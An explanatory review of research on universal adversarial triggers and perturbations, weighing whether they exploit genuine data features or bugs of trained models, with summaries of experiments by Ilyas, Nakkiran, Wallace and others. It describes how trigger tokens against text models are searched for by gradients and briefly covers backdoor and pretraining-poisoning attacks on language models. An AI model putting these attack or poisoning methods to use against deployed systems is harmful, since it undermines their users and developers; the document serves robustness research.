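# Whether universal adversarial triggers reveal real features that models rely on

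## What universal triggers are, and what it means to call them features or bugs

A universal adversarial trigger is one fixed change that pushes a machine-learning model towards a wrong answer on almost any input. Researchers have found such triggers for image classifiers, for models that label text or answer questions about it, and for models that generate text. They still dispute why triggers exist, and Elimadi (2026) calls the origin of adversarial attacks an open area of research in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. One view is that triggers work because they contain patterns that models learned for predicting the right answer in ordinary data. Another is that triggers exploit accidents of a particular trained model. Gorton and Lewis (2025) defend a third view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, that the cause is interference between features that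 a model stores in too little space.

In an early example from image classification, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016) computed a single pattern for GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people could barely see it. Adding it changed the network's label for 78.9% of photographs that had not been used to compute it.

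A universal trigger for text can be a single word. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A person is making music". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found that putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis made a model answer "contradiction" for nearly every pair whose correct answer was "entailment".

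### Definitions and the common objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, or in a way that leaves its true answer unchanged, so that a model gets it wrong. If an image is a list of numbers x and the alteration is another list δ, "slightly" means that the size of δ stays within a limit ε. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which x + δ is adversarial if δ is within the limit and the model's answer changes, either to any other label or to one the attacker picked. The limit stands in for the judgement that a person would still call the picture the same thing.

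There is no standard measure of how much a trigger changes a text, and adding one can alter the text's meaning. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that triggers placed in front of claims changed the claims' meaning most when they were meant to flip a fact-checking model's prediction from "supports" to "refutes". The trigger "nobody" raises the same doubt, since a reader could fairly take "nobody a person is making music" for a garbled denial. Wallace and colleagues guarded against the most obvious cases in their attacks on sentiment classifiers by barring words like "amazing" from the search.

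Most adversarial examples are tailored to a single input. A universal perturbation is one fixed change to pixel values that causes errors when added to most images. A universal trigger, in the narrow sense, is one fixed sequence of tokens (the words, word fragments or characters that a language model reads) that pushes a model towards a chosen output when added to most inputs. In the broad sense, the term also covers universal perturbations of images. "Most" has no agreed threshold, and Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) remark in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that no natural success rate marks the point where a perturbation becomes universal.

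The image and text versions share one objective:

$$\min_{\tau \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\, L\big(f(x \oplus \tau),\, t\big) \,\right]$$

Here τ is the trigger and Δ is the set of triggers the attacker may use, such as all faint pixel patterns or all three-word strings. ⊕ means "add pixel by pixel" for images and "join to the text" for language. The loss L shrinks as the model f comes closer to the target answer t, and E is the average over inputs x from the data distribution D. If a single x replaces the average, the formula describes an ordinary targeted attack. As Park and colleagues point out, universality only adds the constraint that the same τ must be used for every input.

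Some attackers will accept any error. For this goal, *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) maximises the average loss on the correct answers. It also caps the loss that each image can contribute, because otherwise a perturbation that causes a huge loss on one image could outscore one that fools thousands.

For pixels, the search computes the gradient of the loss over a batch of images, which shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel of τ. It then changes τ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and trims it back to the permitted size. Tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so Wallace and colleagues start from a filler such as "the the the" and use the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the loss in each position. They then run the model on the most promising candidates, keep the best, and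 repeat.

### Found triggers and planted ones

Security researchers also use "trigger" for something an attacker plants. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the model behaves normally until a secret pattern appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) uses a harmless version, in which a language model switches from English to German when the trigger appears. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted triggers by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text, and the triggers still worked after later training on clean data.

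An attacker can choose any form for a planted trigger, whereas the form of a universal perturbation depends on the model, as Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. They call the universal perturbation a "ghost" backdoor because it exists in a model nobody has tampered with. The two cases are not entirely distinct, though. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes "natural backdoors", weaknesses of untampered models that take the same forms as known backdoor attacks.

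A planted trigger counts as a feature because someone made the pattern predict the label in the training data, and the model learned that correlation. The dispute is only about found triggers, where nobody knows in advance whether the model learned the pattern from a correlation in the training data.

### What universality adds

An ordinary adversarial example may exploit something very local. The model's decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where its answer flips, may run close to one photograph in one direction, and the attack only has to find that spot. The search for a universal trigger averages over many inputs, so a change that works only with one particular photograph or sentence contributes almost nothing. The resulting trigger must therefore exploit something general in the model. Wallace and colleagues treat triggers as a tool of analysis because an attack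 that doesn't depend on context exposes input-output patterns that the model applies everywhere.

A perturbation can work across many inputs without reflecting a pattern in the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that universal perturbations exist because the decision boundaries near different images are oriented in correlated directions, so one perturbation can move many images across them. They also found that the model mostly assigns the perturbed images a few "dominant" labels, and they suspect that these labels occupy large regions of image space. This explanation does not require the perturbation to contain anything that predicts the dominant label in real photographs. A label's region might be large because of something true about the world or because of how training happened to turn out. Universality therefore shows that the effect is not a quirk of one input, but it could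 still be a quirk of the whole model.

(Success across inputs is also a separate matter from transfer, the success of a trigger made on one model against another. A trigger could in principle fool one network on every image and no other network on any.)

### Three claims inside the word "feature"

Calling a trigger a feature can be a claim about the data, about the model's internals, or about how the model reaches its answers on ordinary inputs.

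A data feature is a measurable pattern in the input that is correlated with the correct label across the data distribution. It is non-robust if a permitted small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. We can check for a data feature without a model, for example by counting how often "nobody" occurs in hypotheses with each label. A data feature may be a dataset artifact, a pattern that predicts the label only because of how people collected the dataset, such as a word that annotators overused when they wrote contradictions.

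The claim about the inside of the model is that the trigger activates a model feature, a direction in the network's internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) that the network uses in its computation. Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds them applying it to single neurons, directions, entries of a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit, all of them internal units on which an experimenter can intervene. Stevinson and colleagues argue that if changing the activations along a direction changes the output, then the network uses that direction and the relationship is not mere correlation. This test is needed because a network can represent a characteristic without that representation ever influencing its output, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

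The last claim is that a model relies on the feature, meaning that removing it from ordinary inputs changes the model's answers or lowers its accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures reliance on a single input variable as the model's expected error after scrambling that variable, divided by its original error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead deletes a property from a network's internal representation and measures the effect on the main task.

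These claims are not always true together. A trigger's success shows the effect of adding a pattern, which isn't enough to establish that the model relies on it, because reliance concerns the effect of removing it. If "nobody" is rare in ordinary hypotheses, prepending it could flip thousands of answers even though the word matters to hardly any ordinary answer.

A trigger might also activate a model feature that plays no role in processing ordinary inputs. *Parasite Features* (2026) discusses "dormant" directions from earlier work by Makelov, which stay at zero on ordinary data but affect the output when unusual inputs activate them. In a network that represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), a trigger might also activate a genuine model feature by activating others that overlap with it, without containing the pattern that normally activates it.

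Conversely, data can contain a predictive pattern that a given model never learns. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concede this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, and allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn the patterns behind adversarial examples.

By the looser test, a model can rely on a pattern even when there is no data feature for it to have learned. This happens when a model has overfitted and its answers depend on a pattern that carries no information. Scrambling the pattern will change individual answers, but the error ratio will stay at 1 because the scrambled version is as uninformative as the original.

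The strong form of the feature view is that the trigger contains a pattern that predicts the label, that the trigger acts through directions the model computes with, and that the model uses the same pattern on ordinary inputs. Proponents of the bug view can accept the claims about the model's internals, but they deny that the pattern predicts the label in the data. An adversarial bug is a weakness of one set of trained weights that corresponds to no predictive pattern in the data.

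### Two possible worlds and what each predicts

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes the disagreement as one between two possible worlds, a framing taken from the paper by Ilyas and his co-authors to which it responds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit arbitrary directions that are irrelevant to the task, and classifiers behave badly on inputs unlike natural images. In World 2, adversarial examples exploit directions that are useful for the task. In Nakkiran's example, an attacker wants a model to classify a picture of a dog as a plane. The attack may tint the picture blue, which really is evidence of a plane because photographs of planes usually have blue backgrounds.

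Nakkiran argues that the worlds are not mutually exclusive. One model can have both kinds of weakness, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that bugs can cause adversarial examples. It therefore makes more sense to apply the predictions to one kind of trigger at a time than to deep learning as a whole.

The two worlds differ most sharply in what they predict about learning from perturbed data. In the relevant experiment, researchers perturb each image in a set towards some wrong class, relabel it with that class, train a new model on the results, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels. The new model should beat chance in World 2, because the perturbations carry patterns that also predict those classes in real images, but not in World 1. Engstrom and colleagues explain the World 1 prediction with a toy classifier that puts a large weight on one input coordinate that means nothing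 in natural images. An attacker can fool this classifier by changing that coordinate. A new model trained on the attacked images will learn to rely on the same coordinate, which won't help it classify natural images. To run the experiment with universal perturbations, researchers can add the same fixed pattern to every image that receives a given label.

World 2 predicts that a trigger made on one model will often transfer to others trained for the same task, since they had the same useful patterns to find. A pure bug view predicts little transfer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains the intuition by comparing models to ordinary software, where different hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. This prediction is weaker than the one about learning, because two networks that share training data and a training method might go wrong in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues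 argue that interference also predicts transfer, because models trained on similar data arrange their stored features similarly.

The two worlds also differ in how making models robust would affect their ordinary accuracy. In World 1, robustness would come with better models, such as ones that overfit less, and accuracy would have no reason to fall. In World 2, Engstrom and colleagues argue, fixing bugs will not be enough, and developers must also control which features their models learn. This suggests that accuracy would fall unless more robust patterns supply the same information as the predictive patterns the model can no longer use.

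How much accuracy a model loses when it stops using a word like "nobody" depends on who wrote the test sentences. If "nobody" signals contradiction only because of the habits of the people who wrote the dataset, the model should lose accuracy on test sentences by the same writers, but may lose none, or even gain some, on sentences by other people.

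## The case that adversarial perturbations carry real features of the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the best-known case for the feature view, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond to patterns in the data that help them classify new images. Earlier researchers had mostly treated these examples as aberrations caused by the many dimensions of image space or by statistical flukes in the training data. On that view, developers could work on robustness separately from accuracy.

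The argument is that developers usually train classifiers for accuracy alone, which rewards any signal that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats is as useful to a classifier as a tail or ears if it predicts "cat" equally well. An attacker can change the classifier's answer by changing that texture, without changing anything a person would notice. On this account, the classifier is doing what its developers trained it to do, and its answer is wrong only by a human idea of which images are similar.

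Ilyas and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations, such as those Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, are also non-robust features. They did not test this, and their experiments used perturbations computed separately for each image.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

The formal definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the correct label:

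$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

The "inf" means that the attacker picks the change to each image that moves the feature furthest from the correct label. A useful non-robust feature passes the first test with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more, so under attack it points, on average, to the wrong class.

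For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived exactly how much usefulness an attack removes:

$$\text{usefulness under attack} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x)\,\big] \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}$$

Here a is the list of weights and ε is the size of the permitted change. The top of the fraction is how far a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and the bottom is the sum's standard deviation over the data.

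Suppose a measurement of an image averages +0.02 for planes and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 over all images. Its usefulness is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.03 reduces its usefulness by 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, to −0.2. Suppose a second measurement averages +0.2 for planes and −0.2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its usefulness is also 0.4, but the same shift reduces it by only 0.06, to 0.34. If the values in each class follow a bell curve, the sign of either measurement gives the correct class for about 67% of ordinary images. Under attack, accuracy falls to 41% with the first measurement but only to 64% with the second. Training for accuracy on ordinary images doesn't favor the second measurement, because both are equally accurate on those images.

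Goh's formula also suggests why universal perturbations might exist. For a linear feature, the most damaging shift depends on the label but not on the image, so one fixed pattern reverses the feature for every image in a class. Deep networks are not linear, so even if the feature view is right, this gives a reason to expect universal perturbations but doesn't guarantee them.

Goh looked for useful but fragile features in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using the task of telling trucks from frogs. Among the basic linear directions in the data, those that capture fine detail were both less useful and less robust, and none stood out as useful but fragile. Goh could construct such a feature by adding many fragile features that were each nearly useless. But a blend of one robust, useful feature and one fragile, useless feature also met the definition. This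 is a flaw in the definition, because the blend predicts the label only through its robust part, while an attacker reverses it through the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such blends, but argue that their experiments rule them out.

### Removing fragile features from a training set

The experiments compare networks trained on specially altered datasets. Ilyas and colleagues built the first of these, the "robustified" set, to contain only features that a robust network uses:

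1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, so that it learns to resist attacks.
2. Take a training image, say of a frog, and record the activations it produces in the last layer before the output.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, and adjust its pixels in 1,000 small steps until it produces nearly the same activations as the frog.
4. Label the result "frog", and repeat the process for every training image.

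In symbols, the third step minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where g gives the robust network's activations, x is the frog and x_r is the adjusted image. The random starting point matters because any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the random image, where it has no correlation with the label "frog". (This assumes that the adjustment leaves the ignored patterns alone.)

They then trained a new network on these images without attacks and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. In the results, ε is the limit on the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

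| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

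Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a fairly robust network, but the control did not. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps barely lowered the network's 48% accuracy under attack. Training new networks with different architectures gave the same pattern, so the images were not simply encoding the first network's weights.

The new network is still much less robust than the one used to build its training set. Ilyas and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The first is a failure to generalise, as robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 fell from 77.33% on the rebuilt training images to 62.49% on rebuilt images that the network had not seen. The second is the difference between rebuilt images and ordinary photographs, on which robust accuracy fell further, to about 48%.

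The new network was trained with all the usual ingredients, including a standard architecture and a standard optimiser, and only the data had changed. In their reply to comments on the paper, the same six researchers (Engstrom and colleagues) infer that no such ingredient can be wholly responsible for adversarial examples. The experiment is less informative about whether ordinary networks rely on the fragile features. Clean accuracy was about ten percentage points lower without those features, as expected if ordinary networks rely on them, but rebuilding the data may have destroyed other useful information too.

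### Learning from wrong labels

In the other two datasets, by contrast, only fragile features match the labels. Both are versions of the test that separates World 1 (bugs) from World 2 (features). Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image until a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it as that class. They drew the target at random for the random-class version and always used the next class on the list for the fixed-class version, so that every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". The changes were so small that, to a person, the new datasets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

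The test used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs from the large ImageNet collection into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The scores are for ordinary photographs with their true labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
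| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks also scored 55% (random class) and 44% (fixed class) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result doesn't depend on one heavily used test set. Under World 1, the networks would have scored no better than guessing, which gives about 10% on CIFAR-10.

The fixed-class version is the harder test because its robust features are misleading. Consider a robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by only 0.1. With random labels, its average correlation with the assigned label starts at zero. An attack that pushes each image towards its assigned label raises the correlation to about 0.1, and a new network could learn to recognise cats from that weak but correct cue. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of the random-class accuracy does come from such leakage,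 at least 23.5% out of 88%. If the labels are always swapped, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to about −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will classify cats as dogs. To do well on real photographs, it has to learn from fragile patterns, even though every training image contains a strong, visible cue that points to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues measured which cue the fixed-class network had picked up by also scoring it against shifted labels, which treat "frog" as the right answer for a dog. It matched the true labels on 43.7% of test photographs and the shifted ones on 16.2%. They then rebuilt the dataset with perturbations computed against a robust network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's answer, so they should contain few fragile features of the target class. The new network now matched the true labels on only 5.8% of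 photographs and the shifted ones on 65.5%. It had learned the visible objects with the wrong names. Perturbing and relabelling are therefore not enough to produce the original result, and the perturbations have to come from a network that is sensitive to fragile features. (The random-class set built with the robust network still gave 25.2%, well above guessing, which is what leakage would produce.)

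The fixed-class result also answers Goh's point about blended features. An attack on a blend would flip only its useless part and leave its useful part paired with the wrong label. If the attacks had worked this way, networks trained on the fixed-class set would have failed on real photographs, but they did not.

These experiments show that the perturbations contain features of the data, meaning patterns that predict the true classes of unaltered photographs. The original network also responds to these patterns, since the perturbations were computed to change its output. The experiments do not measure how much accuracy the network would lose if the patterns were removed from ordinary images, which would test whether it relies on them. Each perturbation was also tailored to one image, so a single pattern that has to work on all images could contain something else.

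Some evidence that images contain useful patterns people cannot see comes from experiments without adversarial attacks. Researchers have filtered photographs so heavily that only the finest detail remains and people see plain grey. Networks trained on these images still classified ImageNet photographs filtered in the same way with 50% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues consider such results complementary to their own. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical data. It also compares the pixels that influence a standard and a robust classifier of organ images, and reports that the robust classifier responds to more anatomically meaningful patterns.

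### How a perturbation could contain a dataset

It may seem implausible that a faint change to one image could hold enough information to teach a network what cats look like. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, show how it can happen in a network with one hidden layer whose training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they barely overlap when treated as lists of numbers. After long training, such a network classifies a new image z by the sign of

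$$\sum_{n} \lambda_n\, y_n\, \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

In effect, the network compares z with every training image x_n, multiplies each similarity by the label y_n and a weight λ_n, and adds up the results. Adding a small multiple of the sum of all λ_n y_n x_n to z raises this score fastest. That sum is a composite of the whole training set, with the images of one class added and those of the other subtracted, and it looks like noise to a person. It depends on the attacker's target class but not on the image under attack, so in this simple setting every such perturbation is universal.

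When a second network trains on perturbed photographs with random labels, the contributions of the photographs themselves largely cancel out, because the labels are unrelated to their content. The perturbations always agree with the labels, so their contributions add up. With enough training images, the perturbations determine the network's predictions, except on test images that closely resemble a few particular training images. The argument is even stronger when the attacker adds the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. The second network then classifies natural images correctly without having trained on any, so it cannot have learned from, say, a real horse in the background of a frog picture labelled "horse".

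Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result without assuming that images are orthogonal, which real images are not. Their result holds for any data distribution and for ordinary gradient attacks, provided that the networks have two layers and are wide enough. Each perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images, but images similar to the one under attack now have more weight. Under three further conditions, which mostly hold for inputs far from the decision boundary, a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled data. The theory covers only low-level features, essentially the pixel values, whereas deep networks also build high-level features that attacks may exploit.

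The theorem concerns agreement between two networks, not the accuracy of either. It holds for any data, including data with meaningless labels, where the first network can only memorise noise and its perturbations pass that noise on. The theorem therefore explains how perturbations can transmit what a network has learned, but the evidence that this includes real patterns is the second network's accuracy on new photographs.

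### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues used a different simple case to show where fragile features come from. The images of two classes form bell-shaped clouds centred at μ and −μ. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier assigns an image x to a class by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary less, because even a small difference in such a direction is strong evidence about the class.

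Distance in the data is thus measured in standard deviations, but the limit on the adversary is set in ordinary length. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A step of length 0.2 covers a fifth of a standard deviation in the first direction and two standard deviations in the second, so the attacker does far more damage by moving in the second. In this model, adversarial vulnerability is exactly the mismatch between the two measures. For a given total variance, attacks add the least to the loss when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures then agree.

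Robust training in this model finds the correct centres but learns a distorted covariance:

$$\Sigma_r \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma \;+\; \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I \;+\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and 1/λ grows with the strength of the adversary. If 1/λ is 0.1, the classifier treats a variance of 0.01 as about 0.137 and a variance of 1 as about 1.19. It therefore cuts the weight on the low-variance direction by a factor of almost 14 and hardly changes the weight on the high-variance one. This loses real information, so robustness can reduce accuracy here, although Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which one classifier is both perfectly robust and perfectly accurate.

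Gaussian data can behave very differently from photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a classifier of Gaussian data can reach perfect test accuracy even if an arbitrarily strong adversary has perturbed its training data, but notes that this does not happen with the image dataset CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model is best used to explain what a non-robust feature could be, while the evidence for such features comes from experiments on images.

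### Fragile features without a trained network

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, predicted adversarial examples for very wide networks without using the trained weights, which should be impossible if such examples exploit accidents of one set of weights. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one image would change a network's output for another. For an infinitely wide network trained in tiny steps, the kernel stays constant throughout training and depends only on the architecture. Anyone with the training images can therefore calculate the trained network's average predictions, and the perturbations that would fool it, before training.

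Tsilivis and Kempe compared these calculated perturbations with ones made from the weights of real two-layer networks, which were wide enough for the theory to apply approximately. The two kinds lowered accuracy by similar amounts throughout training, and both eventually reduced it to 0%.

The kernel also offers a way to list the features. Its prediction is a sum of components, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training images. Tsilivis and Kempe treated each component as a small classifier and measured its accuracy on new images with and without an attack. (They define usefulness by accuracy, while Ilyas and colleagues use correlation.) In telling cars from planes, many of the first 100 components predicted the class of ordinary images but failed under attack, and these fragile components looked like random patterns to people. The components with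 the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. One seemed to follow the main colour of the image, and another its horizontal edges. Training fits the components with large eigenvalues first and the fragile ones later, which would explain why networks lose robustness as their accuracy improves.

This counts against the idea that adversarial examples depend on the particular training run. They could still depend on the architecture, which determines the kernel, and the kernels of practical networks often change considerably during training. Tsilivis and Kempe also found a result that complicates the feature view. When they kept only the robust components of a standard kernel, they could not get a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust. Adversarial training changed the components themselves, in addition to giving more weight to the robust ones. This is consistent with the robustified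 dataset, which contains the features of an adversarially trained network rather than a subset of a standard network's features.

### Weaker evidence and what the feature view concedes

Some findings are about as consistent with the rival view as with the feature view. Methods that make networks more robust tend to make them easier to interpret, and vice versa. This could be because the fragile features are the ones people cannot understand, or because both kinds of method keep networks from fitting overly complicated functions. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, which could be because the networks share features or because they share mistakes. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, which could be because the network loses useful features or because the training constrains it heavily.

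A 2023 review of seven lines of evidence concluded that adversarial examples are mostly features. The reviewer rated only the wrong-label experiments as strong evidence. Two other lines, on interference between stored features and on specially constructed bugs, supported the feature view less strongly. The reviewer considered the kernel results weak support because a feature can exist in a kernel approximation without real networks using it, and called the remaining three lines inconclusive.

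Ilyas and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They say their findings do not rule out other causes of adversarial vulnerability, and they cite Nakkiran for adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and notes that the theory of non-robust features does not address them. Ilyas and colleagues still maintain that models will be vulnerable as long as the data contain useful but fragile features and training does not discourage models from using them.

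## The case that they are bugs of the trained model

A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to useful patterns in the data, and critics of the feature view argue that such failures are abundant. They mostly accept its measurements but dispute what the results mean. In 2019, the online journal Distill invited outside researchers to comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that every attempted replication succeeded, including those by Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical.

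### Perturbations that fool only one network

An ordinary attack can add real evidence of the target class. Nakkiran's example is tinting a picture of a dog blue so that it passes for a plane. Ordinary attacks also make changes that mean nothing in natural images, and Nakkiran looked for an attack that makes only those changes.

His method uses other networks to detect the real evidence. He trained one network f to attack, and ten more with the same architecture and the same data (CIFAR-10) but different random starting weights. For an image x with true class y and target class t, the attack takes small steps that lower

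$$L(f, x, t) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term falls as f moves towards the wrong answer, and the second rises if the ten copies move away from the right one. Real evidence of a plane would affect the copies too, so the attack has to find a change that affects f alone.

Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a freshly trained network that was not among the ten. He also repeated the fixed-class experiment, in which a new network trains on perturbed images, each labeled as the class after its true one. The last two columns show that new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, scored against the true labels and the shifted labels.

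| Attack | Fools f | Fools a fresh copy | New network, true labels | New network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, limit on Euclidean length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled f but almost never fooled the fresh copy. The network trained on the perturbed images learned to assign the wrong labels to the visible objects, so it scored below the 10% expected from guessing.

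Those visible objects are an easy cue, so the new network might have overlooked a weaker but useful pattern. To rule this out, Jennifer Crawford and colleagues repeated the test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) with random target classes, so that the visible objects did not predict the class. The new network reached 11.3% accuracy, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks. At least some adversarial examples are therefore bugs in the strict sense.

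Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say it supports their account of transfer. Nakkiran designed his perturbations only to avoid transferring, but they also turned out to be useless for learning. That fits an earlier result from Engstrom and colleagues, who had trained five architectures on the fixed-class dataset. The original attacks more often fooled the architectures that learned more from it. Nakkiran concludes that standard attacks find features, and that whether an adversarial example is a feature or a bug depends on how the attacker looks for it.

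Nakkiran's figures do weaken one argument made by Engstrom and colleagues. They reject the idea that ordinary attacks contain only a trace of useful pattern, because their fixed-class network matched the true labels far more often than the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's replication with a per-pixel limit, the network matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the shifted ones 40.4%. The useful patterns were still there, since 23.7% is more than twice the rate expected from guessing, but they did not always outweigh the visible objects.

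### Vulnerable networks without fragile features in the data

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no fragile features. Each image is an all-white or all-black square (+1 or −1 in every pixel) with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The squares are easy to tell apart, and a classifier that does so can be very robust. The noise leaves every pixel at least 0.9 from zero, so a classifier that adds up the pixels will withstand any change smaller than 0.9 per pixel.

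He trained a standard network on 10,000 such squares until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was this fragile because it had fitted the wrong labels. A white square labelled "black" differs from the other white squares only in its noise, so to fit the label the network has to respond to the noise and change its answer abruptly between nearly identical images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

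Nakkiran means that the squares have no fragile features under any sensible definition that depends on the data alone. He considers the formal definition of Ilyas and colleagues vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, someone can write down another function that agrees with it on all real images but goes wrong on images very close to them.

Engstrom and colleagues say the squares neatly demonstrate what theorists had already proved, that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They also note that standard networks stay robust on the squares if there is no label noise or no overfitting, so the dataset still plays a part. They are right about that, but a wrong label is a fault in the data, not a predictive pattern.

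Real datasets contain such faults too. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade, 2020) reports several wrong labels in CIFAR and in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and identifies them as one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Robustly trained networks failed to fit some of these mislabelled examples, as expected if fitting them reduces robustness. But removing the wrong labels did not make ordinary networks robust, so label noise is only part of the explanation.

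Even an untrained network can have adversarial examples. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves this for most networks with random weights and layers that narrow with depth. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the change needed is about 1/√d of the input's Euclidean length, where d is the number of input values, or roughly 2% for a CIFAR image. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that an attacker can find such a change in a random two-layer network with one gradient step. These adversarial examples can't come from patterns in a dataset, because the weights were never fitted to one.

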